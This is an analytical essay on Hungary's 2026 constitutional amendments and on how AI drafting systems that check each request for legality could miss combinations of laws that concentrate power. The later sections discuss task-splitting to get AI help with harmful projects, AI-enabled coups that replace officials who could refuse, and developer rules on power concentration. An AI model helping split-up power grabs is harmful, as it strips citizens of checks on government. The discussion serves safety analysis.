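Party loyalty can easily influence these choices, as it shaped how people judged reforms in the Polish experiment on checks and balances. Scholars may be partisan too. Daly observes that most legal writing on democratic decline and repair comes from people with ties to the country concerned, where politics is often highly polarised. Outsiders are more detached but know less, so Daly advises them to test their claims against work in other fields and show drafts to a range of local experts.

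Judges who used such arguments freely would also make the law less predictable. A statute could be valid for years and then become unlawful because parliament passed another one, and a company or official who had relied on the first could not have foreseen this.

A general suspicion of coordinated change would also hurt elected majorities. Parties campaign on programmes whose parts are meant to work together, so coordination alone is no sign of bad faith. Worse, such suspicion would favour whoever changed the institutions first. A party that has captured the courts, the audit office and the budget rules leaves its successors little choice but to change several things at once. Treating their package as suspect for the same reason as the original one would protect the capture.

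To answer this, a defender of combined-effect arguments needs a test that distinguishes the two packages without relying on which party proposed them. Hungary is a good case for trying such a test, because Fidesz in 2010 and Tisza in 2026 each won about 53 per cent of the list vote and used the resulting two-thirds majority to change many of the same institutions.

### The Sixteenth and Seventeenth Amendments

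The Sixteenth Amendment, which parliament adopted in June 2026, limits prime ministers to eight years in office and counts past service. Orbán had already served for twenty years. Renáta Uitz argued while the bill was pending that it was as much an act of self-restraint as a measure against Orbán, because it would bind Magyar too (Uitz (2026), in *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*). That is true, but the limit shut out Orbán at once and cannot affect Magyar before 2034. A limit that counted only future service would have restrained both men equally.

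The government published its draft of the Seventeenth Amendment on 22 June. Parliament adopted it on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session, as reported in bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026). The main changes, which Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, sets out, were these:

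- President Tamás Sulyok's term ended early. His successor, whom parliament elects, serves until a new constitution takes effect or for five years at most.
- Constitutional judges must again retire at 70. This ended the mandates of four of the 15 judges, including the Court's president, Péter Polt.
- The Court regained its full power to review budget and tax laws, and its judges again elect their own president.
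- Tax, public finances and several other subjects no longer require cardinal laws, and the Budget Council lost its veto.
- Judges gained a larger part in nominating the heads of the Kúria and the National Judicial Office, whose terms fell from nine years to six.
- Nobody who has served in parliament for twelve years may stand for it again, which rules out 22 of the 52 Fidesz members at the next election.
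- A new National Asset Recovery and Protection Office will trace and recover public property that people acquired or used unlawfully.

Sulyok signed the amendment on 19 July and left office the next day. He condemned it but said he could not lawfully refuse to sign an amendment that parliament had validly adopted. The government had announced it would start proceedings to remove him if he refused.

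### The government's case and its opponents' case

Magyar's government argued that winning an election was not enough to govern, because Fidesz's appointees and two-thirds rules could still block it. It cited the danger from Hungary's two budget rules as one example. Poland's experience was also a warning. According to Uitz, Donald Tusk's government agreed a reform plan with the European Commission after taking office in 2023, but President Andrzej Duda's vetoes stopped it from carrying out the plan. Hungary had less time, because its claim to €10 billion in EU recovery money would expire at the end of August 2026.

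The government also had a mandate for the removals. Magyar had promised before the election to dismiss Orbán's appointees, and about 70 per cent of poll respondents supported removing Sulyok. But a seat count exaggerates such a mandate. In 2022 Fidesz turned 54 per cent of the vote into 68 per cent of the seats, and Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, calls Tisza's 2026 result a mirror image of that one. Anyone who discounted Fidesz's majority because the election system had inflated it should discount Tisza's for the same reason.

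The feared obstruction was a prediction, and the evidence for it was mixed. Duda had obstructed a new government in Poland, but Sulyok had so far signed every law Tisza passed.

Fidesz called the package "constitutional revenge". bne IntelliNews' *Hungary's president signs constitutional amendment ending his own mandate* (2026) quotes Orbán's warning that if parliament could do this to a president, "no one is safe any longer". Fidesz made a more specific complaint in a document it gave to a Venice Commission delegation in October. According to Gondola's *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát* (2026), the document said that the new asset office had very broad powers and that people had only limited ways to challenge many of its decisions. If this is accurate, the complaint deserves more attention than the slogans, because a new power would be subject to only weak review.

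President Sulyok's own argument, in Sulyok (2026), *Question (and sub-questions) addressed to the European Commission for Democracy through Law*, was legal. He pointed out that since 1990 Hungarian presidents could lose office only for deliberate breaches of the law, which the Constitutional Court had to establish. He argued that if parliament can dismiss a president for political reasons, future presidents will hesitate before they veto a law or send it to the Court. He cited the EU judgment against Hungary over the data protection commissioner, which rests on the same reasoning. He added that a two-thirds requirement does not help when the governing party has two thirds of the seats.

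This is a good argument, and Fidesz's critics had used it for years. Polt also cited the Venice Commission and European courts to argue that a change of majority is no reason to remove a judge.

But both men had benefited from Fidesz's majority, and Fidesz had changed its mind since 2013, when it defended parliament's power to overrule the Court. Nóra Chronowski, in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026), accuses Sulyok of similar inconsistency. In April 2025 he had signed the Fifteenth Amendment without comment, although it let a minister suspend the citizenship of Hungarians with a second nationality. Sulyok could reply that he had no more right to refuse that amendment than the one that removed him. But he published a seven-minute video against the later amendment, and he could have objected to the earlier one in the same way.

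Chronowski's defence of the removal has a similar weakness. She compares the new clause with two that Fidesz wrote into the constitution to end the terms of Supreme Court president András Baka and the data protection commissioner. In her view, the earlier clauses undermined the rule of law, whereas the new one helps to restore it. The wording is almost the same, so her distinction depends on the government's purpose, which supporters and opponents dispute.

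### Critics who shared the government's aim

The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human-rights group, also wanted to undo Fidesz's changes, so the government could not easily dismiss its criticism as partisan. In its *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026), the committee accepted that parliament could, in exceptional cases, remove office-holders before their terms ended. A fixed term protects someone who acts as a check, and that protection loses its purpose if the person has persistently failed to act as one.

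The Helsinki Committee drew on a March 2026 Venice Commission opinion about Poland. The Committee read the opinion as allowing a government to remove protected officials to restore the rule of law if it gives clear public reasons, consults widely, avoids disproportionate harm and has an independent procedure for choosing successors.

Tisza did badly on the first two conditions. The draft's only explanation for removing Sulyok was a "serious loss of public trust". *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, by three of the Helsinki Committee's lawyers (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026), reports that the final version replaced this with a reference to exceptional authority from the voters. People had five days to comment on the draft, although the Helsinki Committee reads Hungarian law as requiring at least eight.

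Amnesty International Hungary thought the government should have used impeachment, according to Logos Press's *Hungary returns to EU rule of law controversy over constitutional reform*. The Helsinki Committee considered this impractical. The Constitutional Court, whose membership Fidesz had shaped, would have decided the case with no deadline. Sulyok had been the Court's president before he became head of state. In June he asked the Court whether an amendment could end an official's term, but seven judges asked to withdraw because of conflicts of interest, and Polt took the case off the agenda.

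The Helsinki Committee proposed ending the mandate of every Constitutional Court judge whom Fidesz had chosen without meaningful opposition involvement, letting those judges be candidates again, and giving the new opposition a real part in choosing replacements. This plan would have removed more judges than the government's age limit, but it would have given Tisza less control over the new appointments. The age limit also removes judges by age, regardless of how they got their posts.

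The twelve-year limit for members of parliament had the weakest justification. Tisza had not announced it before the election, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee could find no connection between it and the damage the amendment was meant to repair. It was also not urgent, since it would apply only at the next election. Its wording treats every party alike, but Tisza is so new that a member who first entered parliament in 2026 can stand again in 2030 and 2034.

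### Removing checks or restoring them?

The answer depends partly on the date from which one starts:

| Change in 2026 | Compared with June 2026 | Compared with April 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of budget and tax laws | Adds a check | Restores a check |
| End of the Budget Council's veto | Removes a check | No veto existed |
| Fewer cardinal laws | Weakens the opposition's power to block laws | Returns tax and pensions to ordinary majorities |
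| Retirement at 70 for constitutional judges | Ends four mandates early | Same age limit |
| Early end of the president's term | Weakens a check | No equivalent |
| Twelve-year limit for members of parliament | Narrows voters' choice | No equivalent |

Whichever date is the baseline, the Court's wider powers look good and the last two changes look bad. The choice of date affects the verdict only on the three changes in between. For those, it is more useful to ask how each change affects people's ability to restrain and replace the government, which is also the test for whether a change is "unconstitutional" in the accountability sense.

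The Budget Council's veto was a check on borrowing, but combined with the president's power to dissolve parliament, it also threatened any new majority. Abolishing one of the two rules was enough to end that threat. Hungary has lost a check on public debt, and voters can judge at an election whether that was wise.

Cutting the number of cardinal laws gave Tisza little new power, because its 141 seats already let it change those laws. The change will mainly benefit the next government without a two-thirds majority, whichever party leads it. The imaginary coalition with 110 seats could now tax high earners to pay for pensions. Some of the cuts are harder to defend. The draft also removed the two-thirds requirement from detailed rules on the State Audit Office and the data protection authority. That requirement can protect their ability to check the government, and the government did not explain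 why it needed to be removed.

As the judges' age limit shows, a rule can be acceptable for the future but objectionable when it takes effect at once. The EU's Court of Justice had condemned Fidesz for how abruptly it lowered ordinary judges' retirement age. Tisza's amendment passed in July and ended the four mandates on 1 September. Restoring an old rule is a better reason than Fidesz had, but the government could have applied the limit only to new judges.

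The vacancies matter more because Tisza kept the rule that lets a party with two thirds of the seats in parliament fill them alone. The amendment did not give the opposition a meaningful say in choosing constitutional judges. Tisza did not gain control of the Court in September, because four judges are a minority of the 15 and the other eleven took office while Fidesz governed. It could eventually gain control if it fills later vacancies in the same way.

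Any fair review has to include such inherited rules. The draft also kept Fidesz's restrictions on political advertising during campaigns, which favour the governing party, now Tisza.

The same test can be applied to both periods. From 2010 to 2014, Fidesz narrowed the Court's jurisdiction, filled its seats and made many policies hard for a successor to change. In 2026, Tisza widened the jurisdiction and made policy easier for a successor to change. Both parties removed office-holders before their terms ended and changed election rules in ways that hurt their rivals. Overall, the Seventeenth Amendment leaves courts and future governments freer to act against Tisza than Fidesz's changes left them to act against Fidesz. This substantial difference does not depend on trusting Magyar's motives. But concluding from it that every part of the amendment is sound would be a fallacy of division. The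 twelve-year limit and the unexplained removal of the president fail the same test as Fidesz's measures.

### The Venice Commission and the next constitution

Sulyok had asked the Venice Commission for its opinion on 29 May. The Commission first planned an urgent reply, but on 13 July, the day parliament voted, Sulyok's office announced that it would follow its ordinary procedure, according to Népszava's *A Velencei Bizottság a korábban jelzett sürgős helyett csak rendes eljárási menetben* (2026). The opinion was then expected in October, but that date was also missed. In the meantime the government added questions about how to write a new constitution, and the Commission scheduled the opinion for its session of 11 and 12 December, according to Sereg (2026), in *Nemcsak Sulyok Tamás, hanem a Tisza-kormány kérdéseire is válaszol a Velencei Bizottság*. In early December there was still no opinion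 on the removal, which had taken effect almost five months earlier.

The opinion may have more influence on the new constitution. Magyar opened the constitution-making process in early December, and the public has until 15 January to comment on a bill that sets out the procedure. *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (Molnár, 2026) describes a 40-member body that would assist the government. The governing party's group would nominate ten members, the opposition groups in parliament six, and parties outside parliament four. Civil organisations concerned with the rule of law would nominate seven, and law faculties and research institutions ten. The bar association, the National Judicial Council and the prosecutor general would choose one each. Magyar expects the work to take about a year and wants voters to approve the result in a referendum.

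This process is much more open than those of 2011 or July 2026, but the body could not decide anything, and the government would write the final text. *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026) reports the view of the political analyst Gábor Török, who finds restraint in the proposal but points out this limit. *Az ellenzék tehet keresztbe Magyar Péter alkotmányozási terveinek* (2026), in Magyar Nemzet, a newspaper critical of the government, warns that nothing guarantees a real dialogue and that the referendum could easily be invalid under the present rules. If it were, Tisza would still have enough seats to adopt the constitution alone.

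Magyar has also said that the process will change the laws on elections and party funding, and that the next election will be held under the new rules. As in 2011, the party that has just won an election will rewrite the rules for the next one.

### Rules for a fair argument

For that election law, the parties and outside observers could choose the criteria before anyone knows whom they will help. Before a draft appears, they could agree to test it on the votes of 2014, 2022 and 2026, and to object if it gives two thirds of the seats to a party with less than half of the vote, as the present law did in 2014. Fixing criteria beforehand greatly reduces false alarms. The hostile reader who searched 66 harmless pairs had a 97 per cent chance of finding something, compared with 14 per cent for a critic who has to name three pairs in advance.

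Critics should also apply the same test to their own side. They can do this by removing the names from a measure and asking whether they would accept it from their opponents. They can still judge two measures differently, as long as the reason is a fact that could count against either party. The Helsinki Committee's criterion for judges meets this standard, since anyone can check whether the opposition took part in choosing a judge. Criteria such as "loyal to Orbán" and "lost the public's trust" do not.

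Anyone making such a charge should name the function that people have lost and trace how the measures caused the loss. Fidesz's phrase "open power abuse" doesn't identify any lost function. Its complaint about the asset office could become a serious argument if Fidesz identified a particular power, a person the office might use it against, and the appeal that this person lacks. This requirement limits the possible charges, because most laws that affect one another do not take away anyone's ability to stop or replace the government.

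The critic should also say what evidence would refute the charge. Suppose the charge is that Tisza is taking over the Constitutional Court. If that is true, the judges Tisza chooses should side with the government when important cases divide the Court. The critic could list the kinds of cases that count, such as those on the election law or the asset office, and agree to withdraw the charge if those judges regularly rule against the government in them. The critic should make the list before the Court rules, because even a captured court may rule against the government on minor matters.

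The think tank Political Capital proposed a similar test for the presidency. It expected Sulyok's removal to look more justified if parliament chose a respected and independent successor, and less so if it chose a loyalist. The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary's New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?* gives the new president's surname as Baka, so he appears to be the Baka whom Fidesz removed from the Supreme Court. His history with Fidesz is weak evidence of how he will treat Tisza, and whether he sends doubtful government bills to the Court will be better evidence.

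Finally, the response to a suspicious package should depend on how easily each possible mistake, allowing a power grab or blocking an honest reform, can be reversed. Suppose a package would do twelve years of harm if it were a power grab, and that a year of harm is as bad as losing a year of benefits. If the package were honest, delaying it would lose half a year of its benefits and annulling it would lose four years. If annulment always prevented the harm, it would be worthwhile only when the chance of a power grab was above 25 per cent. If a delay gave opponents enough time to prevent the harm in one case out of three, it would be worthwhile above 11 per cent.

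Weak evidence can therefore justify delaying a law even when it would not justify striking it down. The case for delay is strongest for measures that a later parliament cannot easily undo. A new majority can restore a tax rule, but it cannot give Sulyok back the months he lost or assure the next president that parliament will never do the same again. Tisza could have passed the budget and court reforms in July and waited for the Venice Commission's reply before removing Sulyok. It would then have faced several more months with a president who could send its laws to the Constitutional Court while the deadline for the EU money approached.

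## Why would an AI system that checks each request for legality miss the pattern?

When Fidesz divided its programme among private law firms, it still needed lawyers to write every part. Governments can now also get drafts from AI language models. Suppose a model checks each request separately and helps whenever the result would be lawful. It would refuse to help a minister forge ballots, but it would have helped with most of Hungary's measures from 2010 to 2014.

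### Governments that draft with AI

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a plan to use AI at every stage of lawmaking, from research to enactment. The Dubai Media Office announced that the system would speed up legislation by "up to 70 percent" and that a new Regulatory Intelligence Office, under the cabinet's secretariat, would run it. Other countries were already using AI to write legislation, as *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea* notes, though many people called the UAE's plan a world first. In January 2026 the UAE government presented a white paper on the idea at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The system would bring together all the country's legislation, regulations and case law, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at the firm, expects the rules for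 businesses to change more often as a result.

The 70 per cent is a forecast by the government promoting the system. If it came true, a ministry could prepare ten bills in the time it now takes to prepare three. Three bills form three pairs and ten form 45, so anyone looking for dangerous combinations would have fifteen times as many pairs to examine in the same period.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with AI. A staff member briefed on the matter told reporters that the department had already used it to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule. Earlier Trump administration documents had urged agencies to use more AI, but none had explicitly called for writing regulations with it. The department chose Google's Gemini, according to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*, and its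 top lawyer told colleagues that they did not need "the perfect rule", only one that was "good enough".

Neither case resembles Hungary's. The UAE is a federation of monarchies and never had most of the checks that Fidesz weakened. An American regulation has to stay within the limits of a statute, and courts can annul it. The reports describe governments that want faster drafting, but a government that wanted to escape accountability could use the same tools.

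### Five causes of the blind spot

An honest reformer and an aspiring autocrat may ask for the same budget veto in the same words. A system that sees only that one task has no basis for treating them differently, so it must either help both or refuse both. Limiting public debt is a respectable purpose, so it will help both. It will also help anyone who asks for a rule that dissolves a deadlocked parliament. Approving each measure separately does not establish whether the two are safe together, as the example of the court and the auditor showed.

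Someone who drafted both rules might notice the connection, but governments rarely give all their drafting to one person. Ministries divide the work among their staff, each official may open a new AI session for each task, and different companies may supply the systems. Suppose two of ten measures are dangerous together, and officials randomly assign the ten to five sessions, two per session. The chance that the dangerous pair shares a session is one in nine. If the danger requires three measures, no session will contain all of them. Researchers have found that people can get AI systems to help with harmful tasks by dividing them into parts that look harmless. A government may do the same unintentionally when it divides work among its staff.

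Memory helps a little. The October 2026 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, has a new section on using past chats and memories, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). An official who drafted both budget rules from one account might therefore get a warning. But the memory of one account does not extend to another ministry's account or to a competitor's system. Developers could look for patterns across their users, though this would create its own risks.

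An AI system may lose the beginning of even a single long conversation. According to OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), ChatGPT may shorten a conversation that has grown too long, keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and users may not know which parts the model can still access. In a long series of reforms, the earliest steps would be most at risk of being cut.

A third cause is outdated information. A model's training text ends months before the model is released. Without newer sources, a model whose training text ended in May 2026 would respond as if Hungary's Budget Council could still veto a budget and the Constitutional Court could not fully review tax laws. Parliament changed both in July. The model would warn about a danger that no longer existed and miss the new asset office. The problem is worst where a check on combinations matters most, because a government that is rebuilding the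 state changes the law quickly.

The client also describes the context. An official who wants a regulator to be able to fine newspapers may explain that publishers can appeal to an independent court. That could be true on the day of the request and false a month later because of another ministry's bill, which the official may never have seen. Microsoft's draft rules for its own models address a related problem. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that under the draft, files, web pages and messages from other AI systems carry no authority by default. This protects a model against instructions hidden in a document, but a briefing note with no hidden instructions can still be wrong about the courts.

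Finally, a captured court or parliament can make the next step lawful. In El Salvador, a careful system would have advised President Bukele's staff against his re-election bid in early 2021 and approved it by the end of September, once the replacement judges had ruled. Hungary's parliament made annulled rules lawful by moving them into the constitution. In both countries, the system would have correctly applied a legal standard that the government had changed.

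### What better legal knowledge would fix

If an AI system read every law and judgment on the day of publication and always predicted correctly how the courts would rule, it would catch a client's legal mistakes, such as a reference to an appeal that parliament had abolished.

The system would also recognise some combinations in places where the law requires judges to consider them. Suppose a ministry in an EU country asked it to draft a law creating a disciplinary court for judges. Under *A.K.*, the system could not assess the law's legality without also examining how the court's members would be appointed. In Colombia, a proposal for a longer presidency would lead it to examine the rules on appointing prosecutors and central bankers.

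Hungary's budget rules had no such protection. Suppose the debt veto had already been in force when an official asked for the dissolution power. Even with both rules on record, the perfect system would have correctly found the new one lawful, since no court could have annulled the pair. The official would have had to ask what the two rules could do together to learn about the danger. The UAE's planned system, with all the country's law in one place, might be good at answering such questions. But the office that runs it belongs to the cabinet's own secretariat, which has little reason to ask how the cabinet's laws weaken checks on the cabinet.

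Some of the missing information isn't in any law. The other ministries may not have published their bills, and no statute records whether the people on a budget council take orders from the prime minister. When a court is captured, predicting its rulings more accurately makes the problem worse. A system that predicted them only roughly might still object to some of what the government wants, while one that predicted them perfectly would approve everything the court would.

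### What developers tell their models about power

Developers also publish tests other than legality for their models. Anthropic addresses political power in the constitution it released for its Claude models in January 2026. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, quotes the constitution's instruction that Claude refuse "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways". Anthropic compares this to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters, and applies it to requests from Anthropic itself.

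Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to meaningful checks, and whether the people involved are acting openly. The question about checks is close to the accountability meaning of "unconstitutional". Anthropic also wants Claude's ethics to act as a backstop if the law itself gets worse. In principle, this covers the captured court, because Claude could object to a measure even if every judge in the country would approve it.

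Claude would first have to recognise the situation. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that Claude often cannot verify who it is talking to, understand the wider circumstances or remember earlier conversations. Claude can partly compensate by imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the best response for the whole group. This makes sense for dangerous chemistry, where even a few bad senders could do great harm. For the budget veto, it favours helping, since most people who want to limit public debt are honest. But the exercise considers the possible senders of a single request, so it can miss the composition problem, in which many requests serve one project.

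Claude's constitution also contains absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Anthropic reserves these for flagrant cases, so a routine clause about budget deadlines would fall under Claude's general judgment. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-use models, so it would not cover a specialised model that a government might order.

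OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on rules. But OpenAI also wants its models to use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover, according to its announcement of the October 2026 version, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company kept its "red lines" unchanged. In the 2025 text, these rule out using the models for mass surveillance or for "eroding participation in civic processes", even where a country's law permits it.

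The red line on civic participation probably would not cover Hungary's budget rules. Hungarians kept the right to vote, but the rules threatened their elected officials' ability to stay in office. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also opposes AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few", but this objection concerns who controls AI more than what a government does with it.

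The Model Spec also limits how far a model may act on its own judgment. Mowshowitz quotes its warning against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". The model should point out consequences a person may have overlooked and then leave the decision to them. If it noticed the connection between the two budget rules, it could warn the minister that the council could bring down a new parliament. An honest minister would probably change the draft, but one who wanted that effect would learn that the plan works. Constantin adds that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

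Another new clause in the Model Spec prohibits models from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden work. The clause matters when one AI system plans a project and assigns the parts to others, because only the planning system has an overview of the project. It does not help when an official divides up the work and gives each system one part.

*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft published a 37-page draft code in September 2026 and was not yet using it to train models. Under the code, a model must fail at a task if success would meaningfully violate the code, so a lawful task may still be unacceptable. But the provisions Hennis describes mostly protect people's control over AI. Models must accept correction and shutdown, stop at an agreed point, and never hide the record of their actions from human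 auditors.

Human control of that kind does not settle who should be in charge. The draft ranks the organisation that deploys a model above the individuals who use it, so if a ministry deploys the model, its policy takes priority over the preferences of a civil servant with doubts. Unless the code forbids the project, human control then means the minister's control. The records are a more useful safeguard, because an independent investigator who obtained them could later reconstruct which drafts belonged together.

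These documents can improve how a model reasons about the requests it receives, but no instruction can make it consider a request that went to someone else.

### Officials who could refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove an old obstacle to seizing power, which is that leaders need other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can resign, delay or tell a journalist. If AI systems that obey the leadership take over enough of their work, the leader no longer has to persuade them. The report is mainly about coups, but it also covers elected leaders who use loyal AI to weaken checks and balances.

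The more officials a project needs, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it. Suppose it needs 100, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. If AI does the work of 90 of them and never exposes anything, the chance falls to 18 per cent.

Copies of the same model are also much less independent than officials, who bring different experiences and consciences to their work. A hundred copies will tend to make the same judgment about the same request, which is another form of the shared control in the five-check example. This uniformity could benefit the public if the model reliably refused to help with a power grab, because a leader could not find a more willing copy. But the leader could still look for another company's model, or run one that anyone can download and modify.

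The argument that replacing people with AI removes a check is stronger for illegal orders than for lawful reforms. An official who is ordered to falsify an election result knows something is wrong. The law firms that drafted Fidesz's programme received ordinary legal work, and there is no sign that any of them refused it, so replacing them with AI would not have removed a working check.

People inside a government, however, carry knowledge from one task to the next. A civil servant who worked on the budget council in March may remember it when a colleague mentions the dissolution clause in May. Officials also answer questions from outsiders, as the head of Hungary's election commission did about the new districts. Nobody designed these habits as a safeguard, and a ministry that replaced most of its drafters with separate AI sessions could lose them without anyone deciding to weaken oversight.

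Resistance is strongest after a law has passed, when somebody has to apply it. Polish judges challenged the Disciplinary Chamber, but an obedient AI in their place would have applied the statute that created it.

Not all resistance by officials deserves protection. Voters choose a government partly so that it can change policy, and civil servants who obstruct lawful instructions aren't accountable to anyone for doing so. Magyar's ministers feared obstruction from Fidesz's appointees, and staff with no political loyalties would have helped them. So when AI replaces officials, it matters which kind of refusal is lost. An official who reports that two bills together would disable the courts provides a check on the government, unlike one who delays a pension reform out of dislike for the minister.

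### AI that follows the law

One response is to make AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as sending messages or running programs with little supervision, refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws in high-stakes settings, especially government. An agent would be loyal to the person or organisation it serves, but only within those laws. The law would impose duties on the agent itself as well as on its developer and user. Earlier proposals would have required programmers to translate statutes into code. *Law-Following AI* argues that this is no longer necessary because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts.

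AI systems that check each request for legality would be valuable against openly illegal requests. They would refuse to spend public money on a party's campaign or to ignore a court order. Law also has an advantage over a company's ethical views as a source of limits on these systems, because it is public and people can change it through politics.

The proposal leaves some room for dealing with unjust laws. It covers a broad set of laws, such as core constitutional and criminal law, but not necessarily every regulation. A duty to refuse illegal acts also doesn't require an agent to carry out every lawful one. An agent could follow the law strictly and still decline to help enforce a cruel but valid statute, if its developer had set further limits.

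Manipulated law is harder to deal with because the core of constitutional law is exactly what a constitutional majority can rewrite. After Hungary's Fourth Amendment, an agent loyal to the Fundamental Law would have had to accept that the Constitutional Court could no longer review the content of amendments. O'Keefe and his co-authors call their account a first step that leaves many questions open, and three ways of filling this gap each have a serious drawback:

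- *Follow the law as it stands.* The agent then accepts each new step as soon as parliament has enacted it.
- *Follow the law as it stood on a fixed date.* The agent could then refuse to help dismantle checks that existed on that date. But a date in 2025 would have protected Fidesz's budget veto against Magyar's reforms, and somebody has to choose the date.
- *Follow the law as independent courts interpret it.* This would have helped in Poland in January 2020, when the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Tribunal disagreed. The agent must first decide which court is independent, however, and in Hungary an independent court could not have reviewed the two budget rules anyway.

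A developer could instead combine a duty to follow the law with an instruction to protect accountability, as Anthropic's constitution does in part. An agent would then refuse illegal orders and question lawful ones that threatened the remaining checks on power. But the instruction gives more influence to the company that writes it. If a foreign company's model declines to draft a valid amendment, the company has obstructed a parliament, and that parliament's voters cannot vote the company out.

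## What would an AI drafting one reform need to know about its constitutional context?

Suppose a ministry asks an AI system to draft a short bill about the country's electoral commission. The commission has nine members with five-year terms, and parliament elects each by a two-thirds vote. The bill would let parliament fill a vacant seat by simple majority if the parties had not agreed on anyone within 30 days. Two seats are empty, and the next election is ten months away.

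The ministry has a real problem to solve. A two-thirds rule lets a large opposition block every candidate, and Spain went more than five years without a new judicial council because its parties could not agree. An electoral commission with too few members may be unable to register candidates or certify a result.

The 30-day limit could weaken the negotiations that come before it. A governing party with its own majority can reject every compromise, leave the seat empty for a month and then choose someone loyal who will hold it for sixty months. The two-thirds rule would remain in force, but the party would have little reason to negotiate.

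### The same bill in two countries

Marland and Tavia are invented countries with identical electoral commissions. Each has two empty seats, and two more terms end before the election.

| Fact | Marland | Tavia | What it means in Tavia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority in parliament | No party has more than 40% of the seats | One party has 55% | The party can fill vacancies alone |
| Terms | Four of nine seats to fill before the election | The same | It gets four seats, one short of control |
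| Dismissal of members | Only a court, for misconduct | Parliament, by simple majority | It can replace all nine members |
| Election appeals | Judges appointed under several governments | Judges mostly chosen by the governing party | A biased decision is harder to correct |
| Recent changes | None in ten years | The commission began drawing electoral districts last year | Control now includes the map |
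| Pending bills | None that matter here | A bill to cut the time for appeals from 14 days to two | Even a fair court may get few cases |
| Undoing the rule | Simple majority | The president, a party ally, can veto a repeal | A new majority may be stuck with it |

In Marland, at least two competing parties would still have to agree on each new member, so the bill is a sensible repair. In Tavia, the third row changes the assessment. With four seats, the governing party would still need the vote of at least one member the opposition had accepted, but it can also dismiss members and so create as many vacancies as it wants.

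The dismissal power was much less useful to the party under the old rule, because the party needed opposition votes to replace anyone it dismissed. The bill removes that requirement without mentioning dismissal.

If Tavia had Marland's rule on dismissal, the bill would still favour the governing party, but it would not give that party control of the whole commission before the election. The favourable verdict on Marland could also change if one party there later won 55 per cent of the seats, because that party could then use the same rule to choose members alone.

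### Georgia's experience

Georgia has tried several versions of this rule. Its opposition boycotted parliament after alleging fraud in the 2020 election, and in April 2021 the European Union brokered an agreement. Under the law that followed, the president nominated the election commission's chair and seven non-partisan members, and parliament elected them by a two-thirds vote. If no candidate got enough votes, parliament could vote again, with the threshold set first at two thirds, then three fifths, and finally a simple majority.

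*Georgia*, an urgent opinion of June 2021 by the Venice Commission and ODIHR, an international election-monitoring office, describes rules that required at least four weeks between rounds. A governing party therefore had to wait at least twelve weeks before it could elect someone alone, and that person would serve only six months. The two bodies welcomed these rules.

The Venice Commission and ODIHR's *Joint Opinion on Draft Amendments to the Election Code* (2023) reports that after the two bodies had approved the draft, the law gained a clause extending the six-month terms until parliament elected a successor. The election commission's chair, whom parliament had elected by simple majority for six months, was still in office in late 2023. In June 2023 the governing party, which had left the agreement, gave the speaker of parliament the power to nominate, lowered the vote required to a simple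 majority, and gave all members five-year terms.

That October the party's new proposal passed its first reading in parliament. It raised the requirement to three fifths, but if a vote failed, a simple majority could decide as early as the following week. The government said the 2021 rules had failed, and the parties had indeed not agreed. The Venice Commission and ODIHR recommended more time between votes and short terms that could not be extended. Parliament adopted none of their recommendations, according to *Georgia*, a Council of Europe news item from June 2024.

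By December 2024 Georgia's opposition had given up its seats in protest at another disputed election. The governing party, alone in parliament, needed no more than a week to pass a law that let the election commission and its district branches draw the districts for local elections. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Amendments to the Organic Law "Election Code of Georgia"* (2025) criticised the speed and the lack of consultation.

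A model with information only about the 2021 approval could cite it as a respectable precedent for the ministry's bill. But the bill leaves out the twelve-week wait and six-month term that made the simple-majority vote less attractive to the governing party.

### Where a model can find the facts

The seven facts in the comparison of Marland and Tavia are mostly public, but some are much easier to find and trust than others.

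| Fact | Public source | Reliability | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the majority | Election results, parliament's website | High, though some independents may reliably back the government | Assume one party could have a majority |
| When terms end | Appointment notices, the commission's website | Usually good, but extensions are easy to miss | Write a rule that is safe for any number of vacancies |
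| Who can dismiss members | Constitution and electoral law | Good if the text is current | Ask for the current text |
| Who hears appeals and who appointed them | Court statutes, records of appointment votes | Good on appointments, weak on how judges will rule | Do not count on the court as a safeguard |
| What changed recently | Official gazette | Usually complete, but scattered over many laws | Ask for a list covering the last five years |
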